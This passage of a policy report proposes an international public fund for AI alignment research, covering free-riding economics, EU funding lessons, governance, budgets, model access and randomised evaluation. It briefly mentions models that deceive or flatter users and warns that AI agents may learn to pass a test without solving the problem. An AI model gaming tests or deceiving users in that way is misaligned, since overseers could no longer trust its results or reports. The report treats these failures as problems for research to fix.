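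The counter-argument is that the country that pays gets benefits the other does not. It trains researchers who may stay, its officials understand AI better, and its companies may adopt the results first. If these benefits are worth €3 million in the example, A gains €1 million by paying alone and €9 million if B pays too, so it will pay without any agreement. The UK government made this argument when it launched the Alignment Project, saying that solving alignment would remove the lack of trust that holds back the use of AI and would preserve Britain's competitive edge.

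Companies also have commercial reasons to fund alignment research, since a model that ignores instructions or deceives its users is a worse product. They will pay to fix failures that customers notice, but they have less reason to pay for research on failures that may appear only in much more capable systems. According to Chatham House, supporters of a publicly funded laboratory also expect companies to supply too few shared goods, such as benchmarks and auditing tools.

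Private gains probably explain why some governments and companies already pay for alignment research, but they don't guarantee enough funding. In the example, a private gain of just over €2 million is enough for a country to pay alone. If ten equal countries shared the same total benefit of €16 million, each would get only €1.6 million and would need a private gain of more than €8.4 million to pay alone. The private gain may also be smaller for countries without a leading AI company, since most of the companies that could apply the results are in the US and China.

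The Alignment Project turned down 41 of the 101 applicants it had shortlisted, which gives some indication of the size of the gap. Funding those 41 at the average grant would have cost about £18 million, which is very little for a group of governments. Some of their proposals may have been too weak to fund, so these figures are an upper limit on what the project missed among its finalists, and they don't cover researchers who never applied.

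### What makes the field unusual

Researchers outside the leading companies often lack access to the models they want to study. UK AISI says it has priority access to top models, but a new fund would have to negotiate its own. Chatham House suggests that researchers who examine a model's internal workings may not need the latest one. However, results from older or smaller models may not hold for stronger ones, and only experiments on the stronger models can show whether they do.

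Computing is also expensive. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, the Alignment Project's maximum grant of £1 million would pay for one researcher's AI use for about two and a half years, with nothing left for a salary. University researchers can do useful work with much less, but they can't repeat the largest experiments.

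AI systems change faster than research funders are used to. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If that pace continued, time horizons would grow roughly a hundredfold over a two-year grant (24 ÷ 3.6, or about 6.7 doublings). The best public models now reach about 27 hours, so by the end of the grant they would be doing tasks that take a person more than a working year.

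The trend may not last that long, and METR measures mostly software tasks. But even if the trend held for only the 240 days that a Horizon Europe applicant waits for a contract, time horizons would more than quadruple. A proposal to supervise AI systems that work for a few hours could be out of date before the researchers receive any money.

Proposals are also hard to judge. In *TASTE*, published in August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton tested this with 92 pairs of safety research proposals in which experts had labelled the better one. They estimated that another human would agree with the label 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At that rate, a majority vote of three independent reviewers would agree about 87% of the time, but researchers in a small field often share teachers and opinions, so their judgments may not be independent.

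AI can't yet take over this work. The best model agreed with the experts on about 55 of the 92 pairs (60%). Random guessing would do at least that well about once in 25 attempts, so this is only weak evidence of skill. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, two scored close to chance and one scored below it.

AI agents are much better at alignment research when they can measure the result. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes how agents at Anthropic worked on ten measurable problems in small open models, including deception and a tendency to flatter users. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

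People had already identified those problems and knew how to score solutions to them. Agents may soon make that kind of research cheap for anyone who can pay for the computing, but choosing which problems matter still depends on a few people. A grant that pays mostly for researchers' salaries could therefore have the wrong budget by its second year, even if the researchers chose the right problem.

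## Designing an international alignment fund

The European evidence comes mostly from one political system and covers subjects such as batteries, brain models and small companies. It is useful for designing an alignment fund only where the same causes of success or failure would also apply to that fund.

### Which European lessons carry over

Some of the faults came from aims that an alignment fund need not have. The EIT counted start-ups and new products because the EU founded it partly to make European industry more competitive. An alignment fund would mainly produce methods, theories and tests, so it has no reason to count companies. The EU's widening measures are meant to narrow the gaps between its members, but a small international fund has no such duty. The KICs also had to become independent of their grants, which pushed them towards services that customers would buy. Much alignment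 research may never earn money, so the fund shouldn't expect its recipients to become self-financing.

These faults would return if governments added the same aims to the fund. That could easily happen, because growth is easier to justify to a finance ministry than safety, and the UK presented the Alignment Project partly as a way to keep its competitive edge. Other faults would probably recur whatever the aims.

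| Fault in the EU's programmes | Main cause | In an alignment fund |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators that counted start-ups and products | Pressure for commercial results | Avoidable if members leave industrial policy out |
| Inflated matching money | Grants that depended on partners' reported spending | Avoidable if recipients need no matching money |
| Large consortia with small shares | Rules and habits that rewarded having many partners | Mostly avoidable, since small teams can do much of the work |
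| A revolt over the goal | One very large award in a divided field | Likely, because alignment researchers disagree about methods |
| Recipients who influenced awards | Partners who judged each other's proposals | More likely, because the field is small |
| Governments that did not pay | Nothing to lose by waiting | Likely, because the results are public |
| Late decisions and contracts | Yearly budgets and several layers of approval | Likely, and more harmful, because AI changes quickly |

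Successful programmes are also imperfect guides to designing an alignment fund. The ERC is good evidence for how to choose projects, but weaker evidence that governments would keep paying into a common pot, because it never bills them separately. CERN's success depended heavily on physicists agreeing on a question that one machine could answer, and alignment research has neither an agreed question nor a single machine that could answer it.

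### Four ways to organise the fund

Once a common pot existed, a single staff applying one set of rules could make funding decisions quickly. Setting it up would be slow, since governments would first have to agree on contributions, votes and a legal form. They would also be trusting one group of people with all the funding decisions.

Coordinated national calls need no new institution, and each parliament can see its own researchers benefit, but national money can run out. In the EU partnership that now runs Eurostars, 12% to 19% of applications in three recent calls went unfunded for lack of national money. The problem could be worse in alignment research if the strongest applicants come from a few countries.

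The Alignment Project is an example of a lead funder that others join. It was able to make its first 60 awards within about seven months of its launch, mainly because it did not need to build an organisation first. The UK's AI Security Institute already existed and, by its own account, has more than 100 technical staff. The disadvantage is that the partners depend on the lead country, as they discovered when the second round did not open.

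A single joint laboratory would be the most ambitious option. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes an "AI Safety Project" modelled on CERN and ITER, with its own engineers, ample computing power and access to leading companies' models. Its size and reputation could attract researchers who would not otherwise work on safety, but it could also draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the most advanced systems. To limit this, the paper suggests letting company researchers hold a second post at the laboratory. According to the paper, companies would probably be reluctant to share models that visiting researchers could copy. The paper leaves open whether a laboratory is the best way to make progress.

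| | Common pot | Coordinated national calls | Lead funder | Joint laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow to set up, then fast | Quick to set up, then slow | Fast from the start | Years to build and hire |
| Overhead | One administration | One in each country | Part of an existing agency | Hard to separate from the research |
| Legitimacy | High if members share control | High at home, weaker as a joint programme | Depends on the lead country | High if membership is broad |
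| Main risk | One set of judges | National money runs out unevenly | The lead country changes its mind | Too much depends on one place and its leaders |

The best option is probably a common pot that starts inside an existing agency. The agency would lend the fund its legal status, payroll and offices, but the members' money would sit in a separate account under a joint board. If the host lost interest, another member could take over as host. This arrangement would give the fund much of a lead funder's speed without letting one government cancel the next round. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria began in a similar way in 2002 and relied on the World Health Organization for administration until the end of 2008.

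### The remit and the board

The fund should pay only for alignment research. It should exclude work meant mainly to make models more capable, as well as the testing guides that the network of AI institutes already writes. The boundary is not always clear, because some alignment research also improves products. A reasonable rule is to exclude work that an AI company would pay for anyway.

The remit should include verification, which lets one party confirm another's claims about an AI system. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, proposes "Global AI Safety and Verification Funds" to fund it. One aim is to let governments confirm a developer's test results and, eventually, each other's compliance with agreements. Verification suits a pooled fund because governments will trust a method more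 if several of them have tried to break it. IDAIS also wants the funds to grow to a significant fraction of global AI research spending. A fund of €100 million a year would be far smaller than that.

The members could start from *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which scientists from several regions drew up, and let applicants propose other topics. That way they wouldn't need to spend a year writing a research agenda, as some Innovation Partnerships did. The paper argues that rivals can cooperate on safety research that gives nobody much of a competitive advantage, as Boeing and Airbus do on aviation safety.

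To avoid a dispute like the Human Brain Project's, the fund should not rely on one method. It could cap any single award at €5 million and any one approach at a third of the grant money. The second cap requires somebody to define an "approach", and applicants will describe their work in whatever way avoids the cap. Giving programme officers with different views their own budgets might work better, because one officer could fund an idea that another dislikes.

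A board of about seven people should set the strategy, hire the director and divide the budget between programmes, but not choose projects. Its members should not apply for grants while they serve or for a year afterwards, and should not work for an AI company. These rules would exclude some of the best-qualified people, so some members could come from fields with similar problems, such as cryptography, statistics and aviation safety. The governments would meet separately once a year, with one vote each, to approve the budget and appoint or dismiss the board.

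### Staff who can decide quickly

Programme officers should be able to approve grants of up to about €300,000 with one colleague's agreement. Larger proposals would also go to three outside reviewers. This arrangement depends on having enough good officers, which the EIT lacked.

An international alignment fund could probably decide on grants within twelve weeks, much faster than Horizon Europe's average of 240 days. Astralis Foundation, a private funder, promises a reply within four weeks and a final decision within eight for its 2026 call for proposals, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*. The call is worth about $10 million, with most grants between $100,000 and $2 million, and the foundation says the first application should take under an hour. A public fund will be slower than this because it has to explain its decisions to several governments.

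The fund should not get this speed by letting AI reject proposals. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reports that a British cybersecurity call had used AI to remove half of the applications before any person saw them. Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reports that CRANE, the organisation behind the call, agreed after a backlash to look at all the applications again. The AI screening therefore probably saved little time. Current models also judge safety proposals little better than chance. They could still check whether applications are complete and find earlier work that officers should read.

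### What governments should pay

Members should pay in cash, commit funding for several years at a time and expect no geographic return. Contributions in kind, with the possible exception of computing time, would recreate ITER's problem of a central organisation that can't choose its suppliers. No government should provide more than about a quarter of the money, so that the fund can survive the loss of any one member.

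Governments may still wait for others to pay. Suppose ten equal countries could each pay €10 million, and every €10 million of research is worth €1.6 million to each of them. A country gains €6 million if all ten pay, but €14.4 million if it alone refuses. One solution is to make each pledge binding only if total pledges reach a threshold.

Suppose ten countries are each asked to pledge €10 million to an alignment fund, and no pledge counts unless the total reaches €100 million. A country that refuses gets nothing, because the others keep their money, so it does better by paying. But a single refusal stops the fund, even if the reason has nothing to do with the fund's merits. With a threshold of €80 million, the fund would survive two refusals, but each country might then hope to be one of the two. Members would probably have to set the threshold fairly low and accept that some countries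 will benefit without paying.

### How the fund should pay researchers

A typical grant could last three years, with the full amount set aside when the fund signs it. Universities would know the money existed before they hired anyone, which they don't under a KIC. After 12 and 24 months, an officer would decide whether the project should continue, change or stop. AI is advancing so quickly that many projects will need to change even when they have gone well. A team whose project stops should get six months' pay to find other work. Doctoral students need a stronger guarantee, because a thesis takes longer than the grant.

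Lump sums fit this arrangement, since teams can move money around without asking. In *Assessment of Lump Sum Funding in Horizon 2020 and Horizon Europe*, Genschel, Chicoș and colleagues (2024) report that 80% of respondents found lump sums gave them flexibility in managing projects, and 63% said financial reporting took very little effort. The assessment is less credible because Commission officials were judging their own policy. CESAER, EARTO and EUA (2021), three associations of universities and research organisations, had criticised its predecessor because half of the participants who responded had not won a grant. The newer survey has a similar weakness, since 1,408 of the 2,637 answers to a question about feedback came from unsuccessful applicants. However, people who had run a project probably gave most of the answers to the questions about running one.

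Only 43% of the experts who judge the budgets thought the process was well designed to prevent inflated lump sums. Research Professional News reported on a study that found lump sums were popular with grant winners but "unsuitable" for the whole of Horizon Europe.

An alignment fund could avoid some of these difficulties because its grants would go mostly to single teams and pay mostly for salaries, which officers can compare with public pay scales. Computing costs are harder to predict, so the fund should provide computing separately and take back whatever a team doesn't use. It should also pay teams for the work they do, including careful work that shows an idea fails.

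### Computing power and access to models

The fund should rent computing power for all its grant holders and negotiate with AI companies on their behalf. A single university has little to offer a company, but a group of governments has some influence. If these governments adopt mandatory testing, they might also gain a legal route to the models. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission have called for such testing.

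Researchers need different kinds of access. According to *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, people who design tests or try to provoke bad behaviour can work through an API, a connection that lets them use a model without holding a copy. Those who study a model's internal workings need its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The fund could therefore offer three levels:

- Any grant holder could run openly available models on the fund's computers.
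- Grant holders whose projects need them could use companies' current models through an API, under one standard contract with higher usage limits than ordinary customers get.
- A few vetted researchers could study the weights of older, less sensitive company models at a secure site that a member government runs.

The access contract should let a company ask for a short delay, perhaps 60 days, to fix a security flaw before researchers publish it. It should not let the company veto publication or cut off one research team while still giving access to others.

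### Published costs and an end date

The fund should publish its own running costs, its grant holders' administrative costs and the value of the time applicants spend applying. It could ask each team to state in its application how many days its members spent on the proposal. Applicants might exaggerate, but their answers would still show whether a change to the form had saved any time.

The fund could last seven years. It would award three-year grants during the first four, and outside reviewers would assess it in the fourth. Member governments, not the fund's staff, should choose the reviewers. If members pledged more money after the review, the fund would continue without a gap. Otherwise it would close when the last grants ran out, by the end of year seven. A small part of the budget should go to maintaining shared tools after the grants that created them end.

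### A budget of €100 million a year

This budget calculation shows the effect of these choices. It compares the lean common pot described here with a consortium programme similar to Horizon Europe, assuming both have €100 million a year and have reached their full size.

The consortium programme rests on these assumptions:

1. The funder spends 5% of the budget on administration, the legal limit for Horizon Europe.
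2. The average project has 11 partners and €4 million for four years.
3. A coordinator spends 40 days on a proposal and each of the ten other partners spends 20, so a proposal takes 240 days.
4. One proposal in six wins, and a day of an applicant's time is worth €345.
5. Grant holders spend 8% of their money on administration, the middle of the range they report.

These are the assumptions for the common pot:

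1. The fund employs 12 programme officers and 12 other staff, at €150,000 each including offices and travel. It spends another €2.4 million on reviewers, audits, legal advice and evaluation.
2. Computing power and model access cost €24 million.
3. The remaining €70 million pays for grants averaging €1 million over three years, each to one team.
4. Ten teams apply for each grant and spend two days on a short application. Two of them then spend 15 more days each on a full one. A day again costs €345.
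5. Grant holders spend 6.5% of their money on administration, because lump sums save them about 1.5%.

| Per year | Consortium programme | Lean common pot |
|---|---|---|
| Funder's own costs | €5.0 million | €6.0 million |
| Grants | €95.0 million | €70.0 million |
| Shared computing and model access | Included in grants | €24.0 million |
| New projects | 24 | 70 |
| Grant holders' administration | €7.6 million | €4.6 million |
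| Left for research | €87.4 million | €89.4 million |
| Applicants' time, outside the budget | €11.8 million | €1.2 million |
| Research per €100 of total cost | €78 | €88 |

Nearly all of the lean fund's advantage over the consortium programme comes from saving applicants' time. Its research budget is only €2 million larger, and it looks worse by the usual measure, since it spends 6% on its own administration and the consortium programme spends 5%.

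The result depends on the assumptions, especially the short applications. If the consortium programme also used two stages, and only a third of applicants did the last three quarters of the application work, its applicants' costs would halve. It would then provide about €83 of research per €100. If the lean fund needed twice as many staff, its figure would fall to about €85. With both changes, the difference would almost disappear.

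The calculation does not measure the quality of the research, but the two designs would also divide the money very differently. A consortium partner would receive about €91,000 a year on average, roughly enough for one junior researcher, while a team in the common pot would receive about €333,000 plus computing power. Each officer in the lean design would have 17 or 18 active projects, few enough to know them well.

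The common pot should still be able to fund a consortium when the research needs one, but proposals should get no extra credit for having more partners.

### Objections

Treasuries will want some of their money spent in their own countries. The fund can offer governments other benefits, such as placing their officials on its staff for a year or two and briefing them early on results. It could also pay for training in countries with few alignment researchers, from a small separate budget that does not affect the ranking of proposals. A government that wants contracts for its own industry may still refuse to join. Letting it stay out is probably better than accepting its money in exchange for contracts.

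A single fund might back the wrong ideas. The caps on awards and approaches reduce the risk, but programme officers with different views may still have similar training and blind spots, which is a good reason to keep national and private funders. If each of three funders rejects a promising but unusual idea half the time, and they judge independently, all three will reject it only one time in eight. The drawback is that applicants have to apply more than once.

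The fund could reduce that cost by accepting applications that another funder has already judged good but could not afford to support. It might have started quickly with the 41 shortlisted teams that the Alignment Project turned down. Members should also agree not to cut their national schemes to pay for the fund, although that promise is hard to enforce.

Companies may gain too much influence if the fund depends on them for models. The fund should keep company money out of the common pot and work with several companies, so that no single one can stop its research. It should also publish every case in which a company refuses or withdraws access. These measures can't force a company to cooperate, and researchers may still avoid topics that could upset one. Working on openly available models only partly protects against company influence.

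Public money could still make the field more independent. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of philanthropic money depends on the stock listings of two AI companies. Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated a security breach involving OpenAI's AI agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. If donors' wealth depends on AI companies, a fall in those companies' shares could reduce the money for checking their work. IDAIS wants many governments and philanthropists to fund safety research, also to keep it independent.

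Security rules will also limit who can join. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) makes early membership for both the US and China look unlikely. A fund without them could still do useful work, though most leading AI companies are based in those two countries. The 21 countries that called for mandatory testing are possible founding members, although signing a statement commits a country to much less than paying into a fund.

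A grant fund has an advantage over a joint laboratory because most of its work involves no secret models. It can publish that work and apply nationality or security checks only at the site that holds companies' model weights. Chinese and American researchers could then take part in the open research even if their governments never joined the fund. The fund would need to limit some of what it publishes, since a detailed account of how to defeat a safety measure could help people misuse AI.

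The last objection is that AI agents may soon do much of the research, in which case a fund that pays mainly for salaries would be spending on the wrong thing. The €24 million computing budget is already tight. It would support only about 50 people, or one for every four active projects, if each used $2,400 of computing a day, as OpenAI's median researcher does. The board should be able to raise computing's share each year, and teams should be able to exchange unspent salary money for computing at a break point.

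AI agents do best when they can measure their progress, so the fund could pay researchers to turn a vague worry, such as deception that appears only in long tasks, into a test with a score. The fund could then buy computing time for agents to work on the problem. Agents may learn to pass the test without solving the problem, so other researchers should check the results against tests the agents haven't seen.

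### Testing the fund's own design

The fund could provide the comparison that the evaluators of the EU's programmes lacked. It would fund the clearly best proposals, reject the clearly weak ones, and draw lots among those that reviewers could not separate. The winners and losers of the draw would be alike on average, so later differences between the two groups would come either from the grants or from chance.

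The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences in the UK, began awarding grants by lottery in 2022 among applications that met its quality threshold. It wanted a simpler, more transparent process that was less work for assessors and less open to unconscious bias. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports that many more researchers from ethnic minorities had applied and won, and that rejected applicants found the result easier to accept. But those grants were worth only £10,000. A lottery for €1 million would be harder to defend, so it should cover only proposals that reviewers cannot rank against each other.

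New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery since 2013. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, compared winners and losers among 88 of its applicants over an average of 3.8 years. This is a much fairer comparison than most evaluations make, but the sample is small. With n people in each group, a study has a good chance (80%) of detecting a difference of about

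2.8 × √(2/n)

standard deviations, at the usual 5% level of significance. If the 88 researchers had split evenly, n would be 44 and the smallest difference the study could reliably detect would be about 0.6. That is enough to move a researcher from the middle of the field to about the 73rd percentile.

An alignment fund would face the same limit. Suppose it draws lots among 40 similar proposals a year and funds 20. After one year, it could detect only a very large difference between the funded and unfunded groups, about 0.9 standard deviations. After four years, with 80 projects in each group, it could detect a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations. Few projects would be finished by year four, so the main result would come later. Reviewers should judge the work without knowing which applicants were funded.

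Smaller experiments would give quicker answers. The fund could randomly assign half of its medium-sized applications to an officer and the rest to a panel. It would learn within months how much time the officers saved, and later whether they had chosen worse projects. It could also hide applicants' names from half of the first-stage reviewers.

The European Commission hid applicants' names in 16 calls for proposals. The share of participants from widening countries fell by 3.3% in the first stage, compared with 9.4% in ordinary calls. But legal rules prevented the Commission from choosing at random which applicants within a call would be anonymous, so differences between the calls may explain the result. The alignment fund's founding agreement should explicitly allow randomised trials, because changing it later would need every member's consent.
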